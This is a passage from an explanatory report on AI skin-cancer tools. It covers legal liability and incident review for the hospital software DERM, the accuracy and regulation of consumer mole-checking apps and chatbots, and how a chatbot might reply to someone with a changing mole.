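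A doctor may be able to reduce their legal risk by looking twice. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a 2026 study in which nearly 300 mock jurors judged a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. Some read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, and others that the radiologist had looked both before and after seeing the AI's result. According to Penn State, nearly 75% of the first group thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care, compared with 53% of the second. Recording a decision before seeing the software's label may therefore protect the doctor as well as the patient, though it takes more time.

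These participants read short summaries online and did not hear witnesses or discuss the case with other jurors. In England, a judge who hears expert evidence decides negligence cases, so the German doctors may be a better guide there than American jurors. The German doctors were the most forgiving group, but they too gave their lowest rating to a doctor who rejected standard advice. People may also blame doctors too readily. Bettelheim describes work by Johns Hopkins researchers showing that people consistently hold physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

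### Investigating each miss

When DERM wrongly clears a melanoma, Skin Analytics has a panel of three dermatologists and an AI expert review the photographs and the pathology report, according to the 2023 study of Birmingham and West Suffolk. The panel decides whether DERM should never have assessed the lesion, whether there was another technical problem, whether the cancer looked unusual or whether the AI performed badly. If the patient has come back with the same lesion, the panel also judges whether the cancer was already there at the first visit. The results go into a register so that the company can look for patterns.

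In that study, the older version of DERM had cleared two melanomas growing beneath the skin with no change on the surface. The review concluded that these lesions had not been suitable for the service. That sounds right, but it moves responsibility from the software to whoever accepted the lesion for assessment. The company has an interest in such findings, and a hospital would have an interest in blaming the AI for a miss caused by a bad photograph. The panel should therefore include dermatologists who don't work with the company or the hospital.

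An independent panel would not have much work. DERM missed about 20 invasive melanomas and 44 squamous cell carcinomas in the company's two years of monitoring data, or fewer than three cancers a month. If four people each spent two hours on every case, they would need about 250 hours a year in total. These are only the misses that somebody found, but even three times as many would be manageable.

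The maker must also tell the regulator about serious incidents. Under rules in force in Great Britain since June 2025, it generally has 15 days to do so, or less if a patient has died. Staff and patients can also report problems through the regulator's Yellow Card scheme. It is harder to say whether a missed melanoma counts as an incident when some misses are expected. If companies treated every miss within the stated rate as normal performance, the regulator might not learn that several came from the same camera. Reporting every missed invasive melanoma would avoid this and, on the company's figures, would mean about ten reports a year.

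Regulators in the UK and the US require makers to monitor their devices after sale but don't specify what data to collect or how often, according to the 2023 study. Its company and hospital authors want makers to agree a procedure for reviewing misses before a hospital starts using the software, and to publish their results. They also suggest keeping second reads until the software has met its target for at least six months at two or more sites. Bettelheim reports that American hospitals want developers to do most of the monitoring, while AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, opposes extra monitoring that doesn't reflect a product's actual risk. Hospitals need to do some of the monitoring themselves because they hold the biopsy results and see the patients who come back.

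### Telling the patient

English hospitals have had a legal duty of candour since 2014. When an unintended or unexpected incident in a patient's care causes at least moderate harm, the hospital must tell the patient in person as soon as it reasonably can. It must give a truthful account, apologise, explain what further enquiries it will make and follow up in writing. The duty applies whether or not anyone was at fault, and an apology is not in itself an admission of liability.

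The woman with the melanoma on her calf would very probably qualify, since she needs treatment that she would otherwise have avoided. But the hospital has to realise that DERM missed the melanoma. She may go to a different hospital, or the surgeon who removes the melanoma may not know that DERM cleared it a year earlier. She may assume that a harmless mole turned cancerous, and if nobody corrects her, she won't know that she might have a claim. Hospitals could prevent this by checking every new melanoma against the photographs of moles that DERM has cleared.

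A senior clinician with authority over how the hospital uses DERM should tell her that software assessed her photograph, that no doctor looked at it, and whether the melanoma was visible at the time. The clinician should also tell her who is reviewing the case and how to get independent advice about compensation. An apology means more coming from someone who can say what will change than from a doctor who had nothing to do with the decision.

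Some misses fall below the legal threshold. If a melanoma that DERM cleared is still in situ when a surgeon removes it a year later, the patient may have suffered no lasting harm. The hospital should tell them anyway, because they may have other moles that DERM has cleared.

The hospital may also need to contact patients who have not come back. If a review traces a miss to a faulty lens, other patients photographed with it may have been wrongly cleared too. A hospital that stored its photographs could also recheck cleared moles with each new version of DERM. If a new version flagged 200 of 10,000 cleared moles, a dermatologist could check those photographs in about 33 hours and call back anyone whose mole looked suspicious.

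## When people check their own skin with an app or a chatbot

A person can photograph a mole at home and get an all-clear without a trained person taking the picture or any doctor, nurse or hospital being involved. If the result is wrong, no clinic will write to tell them. When DERM misses a melanoma, the hospital has to tell the patient what happened, and the patient can claim against it. The maker of a phone app will probably never find out about a melanoma its app missed, because nobody sends it the biopsy result.

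Dermatology Times' *EADV Review Reveals Gaps in Safety, Privacy, and Validation for Dermatology Apps* (2026) describes a European review of 420 dermatology apps, of which 60% were for patients and 94% were free to download. A 2026 update counted 38 AI tools for detecting skin cancer. General chatbots will also give an opinion on a photograph of a mole.

### What a disclaimer does

Makers usually state that their product does not give medical advice. Google did this with DermAssist, an app it launched in 2021. Users uploaded three photographs and answered a few questions, and the app suggested possible skin conditions. *Direct-to-Consumer AI Health Services* (Chia, Beck and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a case study. On the app's website, Google warned that DermAssist was for information only and was meant for people "not seeking a diagnosis". But it also said there that the app could identify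 more than 90% of the most commonly searched-for skin conditions, and it said in its announcement that its AI was as accurate as American dermatologists. Google withdrew the app in 2024 without giving a reason.

A person using an app isn't anyone's patient, but Chia and colleagues, starting from Australian law, argue that the maker still owes the user reasonable care, both in how well the product works and in explaining its limits. They think DermAssist may have fallen short because its other claims contradicted its prominent warnings. In the UK, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 prevents a business from using its terms to escape liability for death or injury that its negligence causes. A disclaimer can still help the maker, since a user who ignored a clear warning will find it harder to show that relying on the result was reasonable.

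Marlies Wakkee, a dermatologist at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, and her team asked 50 patients who wanted to see their GP about a lesion what they would do if an app called it low risk. Half said they would stay at home, according to MDedge's *AI Skin Cancer Apps*. The team is now studying what people actually do, which could differ.

### Ten apps tested on the same patients

Murad Alam of Northwestern University and colleagues tested ten skin cancer apps available in April 2026 on two photographs from each of 193 patients, and published the results in *Annals of Internal Medicine* on 1 December. No app reached both 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. *Приложения с искусственным интеллектом плохо распознали рак кожи* (Гоменюк, 2026), a Russian news report, says that for cancers and pre-cancers together, sensitivity ranged from 42.2% to 96.4% and specificity from 0% to 80%. Two apps reached 90%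 sensitivity, and one reached 80% specificity.

For melanoma alone, sensitivity ranged from 0% to 100%. The dermatologist Angela Lamb, who was not involved in the study, pointed out in ABC News' *Doctors warn about skin cancer detection app use* (2026) that one app missed all 20 melanomas. Twenty is a small sample, but even an app that caught only 14% of melanomas would miss 20 in a row only about 5% of the time.

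Two apps caught all 20 melanomas, but their specificity was 15% or less, so they flagged at least 85 of every 100 harmless lesions. An app that flagged 85% of photographs at random would catch all 20 about one time in 25. These apps may be slightly better than random flagging, but people could get nearly the same protection by seeing a doctor about every mole.

Even an app that met both benchmarks would produce many false alarms at home, where melanoma is much rarer than in a clinic. Suppose, as a guess, that people photograph 10,000 moles and 50 are melanomas. The app would catch 45 and miss 5. It would also flag 1,990 harmless moles, so only about one in 45 flagged moles would be a melanoma.

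Earlier tests were also disappointing. Physics World's *Smartphone apps fall short on skin cancer diagnosis* covers a 2020 review in which SkinVision, one of the best-known apps, caught 80% of cancers and pre-cancers and cleared 78% of other lesions. The reviewers expected it to do worse in ordinary use. Memorial Sloan Kettering's *A Warning Against Using Phone Apps To Detect Skin Cancer* reports that in 2022, a team at a New York cancer hospital found that the apps it tested were 59% accurate on average. The three studies used different apps and measures, so they can't show a trend, but none found an app that a person could safely use in place of a doctor.

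### Two chatbot models and a network from 2015

Lynch compared GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 with the older image network on 200 lesions, half of them safe to discharge. Each lesion came with a close-up and a dermoscopic image. All three models had to choose among six diagnoses, and the two chatbots could also answer "unsure". The table shows how many lesions each model diagnosed correctly.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Older network |
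|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma (30) | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Basal cell carcinoma (25) | 25 | 18 | 24 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma (25) | 12 | 5 | 16 |
| Actinic keratosis (20) | 10 | 12 | 9 |
| Harmless mole (50) | 16 | 33 | 37 |
| Warty growth (50) | 13 | 6 | 26 |
| All lesions (200) | 84 (42%) | 85 (42%) | 125 (62%) |

The network clearly did better overall, but it would have falsely reassured more people with melanoma. GPT-6 Astra wrongly labelled 14 of the 30 melanomas as basal cell carcinoma, but someone who is told they have a skin cancer will probably see a doctor. It named another 8 correctly, so it called at least 22 of the 30 some kind of cancer. The network called 14 melanomas a harmless mole or a warty growth. If people had acted only on the first answer, the network would have falsely reassured 14 people with melanoma and GPT-6 Astra no more than 8.

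GPT-6 Astra achieved this partly by raising false alarms. It labelled 75 lesions as basal cell carcinoma when only 25 were, and at least 13 of the rest must have been harmless. A lower melanoma threshold would also make the network more cautious.

The test has several limits as a guide to home use. Doctors had biopsied every lesion, so even the harmless ones had worried somebody, and the moles people photograph at home should be easier to classify on average. But few people have a dermoscopic lens at home. Lynch trained the network on 68,011 images from the public archive that released the test set. The training images did not include the test patients, but the network probably still benefited from having seen similar kinds of photograph. With only 30 melanomas, the difference between 11 and 13 could easily be due to chance. An older network is also a weak standard of comparison, since one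 of this type did much worse than experienced doctors in the study of 652 physicians.

The most important limit for patients is that Lynch asked the questions a clinician might ask and gave the models no history. Someone checking a mole at home would probably mention that it had grown, and a chatbot could ask whether it had bled. That might make its advice much safer, but this would need to be tested. GPT-6 Astra was 95% confident that a melanoma with very little pigment was a basal cell carcinoma, so its confidence is not a reliable sign that it is right.

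### The case for checking at home

Patients on the NHS urgent pathway may wait weeks, and many people elsewhere have no affordable doctor. A phone app gives a result immediately, at any hour, and may prompt someone who has ignored a mole for a year to get help. Chia and colleagues think it is acceptable to offer people a lower standard of service than a doctor's if they understand that it is lower and might otherwise get no service. They regard the loss of DermAssist as a setback for the same reason.

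The best test of these benefits is a Dutch trial of SkinVision that Wakkee presented in 2026. Her team invited about 226,000 adults insured with one company, and just over 19,000 took part. Half had free use of the app for a year, and the researchers told the other half to visit their GP if a lesion worried them. SkinVision supported the trial.

| Share of participants over 12 months | App | No app |
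|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 0.26% | 0.31% |
| Any skin cancer | 2.66% | 2.27% |
| Seen by a health service for a benign lesion | 3.9% | 2.6% |

Only the difference in the last row was too large to be explained by chance. For every 1,000 people given the app, about 13 more sought care for something harmless. If the difference in skin cancers were real, about four more people per 1,000 were also diagnosed with skin cancer, which would make the extra visits well worth it. But that difference could easily be chance, and many of the extra cancers would probably be kinds that rarely spread. There were only about 25 melanomas in one group and 30 in the other, too few to show whether the app helps or harms people with melanoma.

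The comparison also made it hard for the app to show a benefit. People who joined the trial were nearly three times as likely to be diagnosed with a skin cancer or pre-cancer that year as those who ignored the invitation. Wakkee suspects that the participants without the app were unusually ready to see their GP. If so, a reminder to get a worrying lesion checked may work about as well as an app.

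Whether an app does more good than harm depends on who uses it. Among 100 users with melanoma who would have seen a doctor anyway, an app that catches 90% of melanomas wrongly reassures 10, and if half of those stay at home, 5 are worse off. Among 100 users with melanoma who would not have gone, the same app flags 90, and if 80% of those then see a doctor, it helps 72. The app helps as many people as it harms if it reaches about 7 people of the second kind for every 100 of the first. An app that catches only half of melanomas would need to reach about 63. The 80% is a guess and the figure for staying at home comes from a survey of intentions, but the calculation shows that a good app can be worth having and a mediocre one probably isn't, unless it reaches people who avoid doctors. About 1% of the Dutch people entitled to free use of SkinVision had taken it up by 2021, and these were probably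 people who already worried about their skin.

A home app might be more useful for tracking skin lesions than for diagnosing them. Some melanomas stand out only when compared with an earlier photograph, so an app that stored a dated picture and prompted the user to take another six weeks later could help a doctor see the change. It would also give users some of the safety-netting they now lack.

### What makers leave out

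In *Ethical implications of artificial intelligence in skin cancer diagnostics*, Shah, Arecco and colleagues examined two apps available to the British public, SkinVision and Scanoma, using published studies, regulatory documents and the companies' websites. One company gave extensive detail about how it had developed its algorithm, but the other gave too little. They were also concerned about the small number of studies and their quality and consistency. Neither company had done much about possible bias by skin tone, and one app excluded people with darker skin from its intended users.

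If an app's maker has no evidence that it works on dark skin, excluding people with dark skin is honest, but it leaves them without the tool, and doctors already tend to find their melanomas later. Including them without evidence would be worse. Accuracy figures can easily hide a lack of evidence, as DermAssist shows. Its training set included 46 patients with the darkest skin type, 0.3% of the total, and its test set included one. The model classified that patient's case correctly, so the published accuracy for the group was 100%. Readers could find these details only in the supplementary material of a scientific paper.

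Chia and colleagues argue that publishing more figures won't solve the problem, because users can't be expected to interpret them. They compare it to handing people the clinical trial reports for a drug and asking them to decide whether to take it. One of their examples is a model (not a medical one) that was 94.6% accurate and found only 1 of the 898 cases it was looking for. They propose "precision consent", in which the software itself gives each user the warnings that apply to them, as a good doctor would. They describe three techniques that could help:

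- The software could detect that a photograph is unlike its training images, and warn a user with dark skin that the result is less reliable for them.
- It could ask users how they weigh a missed cancer against a false scare, and set its threshold accordingly.
- It could decline to answer when it is too uncertain, and tell the user to see a professional.

The third option, withholding uncertain results, seems the most useful because the user doesn't have to understand probabilities. Clinicians missed more diagnoses when software did this, but at home the software can replace the missing result with a firm instruction to see a doctor. An app that often gives no result looks useless to customers next to a competitor that always gives one, so regulators would probably have to require this approach.

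Letting users set the threshold is riskier. Someone who dreads bad news may choose the setting least likely to produce it, a choice a doctor would try to talk them out of. It would be safer to let users make the app more cautious than its default but not less. All three techniques also depend on the model's estimate of its own uncertainty, which makers would have to check on photographs that users took at home. Google trained DermAssist on pictures that GPs' surgeries sent to dermatologists, and photographs taken at home are rarely as good.

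### One law for apps and another for chatbots

Regulators in the EU, the UK and the US decide whether a product is a medical device mainly by what its maker says it is for. An app sold to check moles for cancer is a medical device, but a general chatbot usually isn't if its maker doesn't promote it for diagnosis, even if thousands of people show it their moles.

EU rules on skin apps have become stricter. Under the older rules, many makers put their apps in class I, the lowest-risk group, which Physics World notes also includes plasters and reading glasses. Makers of class I devices declare that their products meet the rules, without any outside check. DermAssist got its CE mark, the symbol that lets a device go on sale in Europe, this way. Since 2021, software that informs a diagnosis has normally belonged in a higher class, which requires assessment by an independent body. Some older apps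 may stay on sale until the end of 2028 while they go through this assessment.

British rules are based on the older EU ones. In 2022 the UK's regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), announced that it would move more software into higher risk classes. In 2023 it said that a general language model was unlikely to count as a medical device if its developer made no medical claims for it, but that one adapted for a medical purpose probably would. Shah, Arecco and their co-authors judged the oversight of the two apps they studied inadequate.

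Under American law, software that diagnoses disease from a photograph is a medical device and normally needs authorisation from the FDA. Yet *Concerns About AI-Based Dermatologic Mobile Apps* (Munz, 2024) reports that by March 2024 the FDA had approved none of the AI dermatology apps available. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, took action in 2015 against the marketers of two apps, MelApp and Mole Detective, for claiming without adequate evidence that the apps could assess melanoma risk from a photograph.

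A company has to show that its skin app is safe before selling it in Europe, but someone with a worrying mole can instead show a photograph of it to a chatbot whose maker has never had to measure how many melanomas it misses. The EU requires that people know they are talking to a machine, but that does not improve the chatbot's answers.

If regulators treated every program that can answer a medical question as a device, they would have to license search engines too. A narrower rule would apply only to verdicts on lesions. If a chatbot tells people that the lesion in their photograph is harmless, its maker should have to test it as a skin app and publish the results. A maker that doesn't want to do that should train the chatbot not to give an all-clear from a photograph. The chatbot could still explain what melanoma looks like and urge people to see a doctor, which carries much less risk.

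### What to say about a changing mole

A chatbot should tell someone with a changing mole to see a doctor, however harmless the photograph looks. Suppose the mole has about a 2.5% chance of being melanoma, the same as the lesions GPs refer urgently. Then 25 out of 1,000 such moles would be melanomas. A program that catches 80% of melanomas and clears 78% of harmless moles, as SkinVision did for a broader group of lesions in the 2020 review, would clear 5 of the melanomas and about 760 harmless moles. A person given the all-clear would still have a 0.65% chance of melanoma. If a missed cancer is 200 times as bad as a needless referral, a service should refer anyone whose chance is above 0.5%, which includes this person.

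But if 1 in 400 moles that haven't changed for years is a melanoma, the same all-clear brings the chance below 0.1%. Sending everyone to a GP would repeat the mistake of the apps that flag nearly everything. The chatbot should therefore ask about history before it comments on the picture.

An app or chatbot could ask questions based on existing medical guidance. American health officials advise people to see a doctor about the A to E signs: asymmetry, a jagged border, uneven colour, a diameter larger than a pea, and evolution over weeks or months. Under NICE's referral guidance, GPs score two points each for a change in size, an irregular shape and irregular colour, and one each for a diameter of 7 mm or more, inflammation, oozing and a change in sensation. Three points justify an urgent referral. People can answer most of these questions without a good camera. However, a low score can't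 rule out melanoma, because some melanomas are small, pink and regular.

A suitable reply to someone whose mole has grown and darkened over two months might be:

> Please book an appointment with your doctor this week and tell them that the mole has grown and darkened. Most changing moles are not cancer, but some are melanoma, which is much easier to cure when found early. I can't rule out melanoma from a photograph, even if the mole looks ordinary. If it has bled, itched or become sore, mention that when you book. Take a photograph today with a ruler beside the mole and bring it with you. If the doctor says the mole is harmless but it keeps changing, go back.

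The reply starts with what to do, because people may stop reading after a reassuring sentence. It doesn't name a likely diagnosis. If it began by saying that the mole was probably a warty growth, many readers would remember only that, and a warning at the end would help them no more than DermAssist's disclaimer helped its users.
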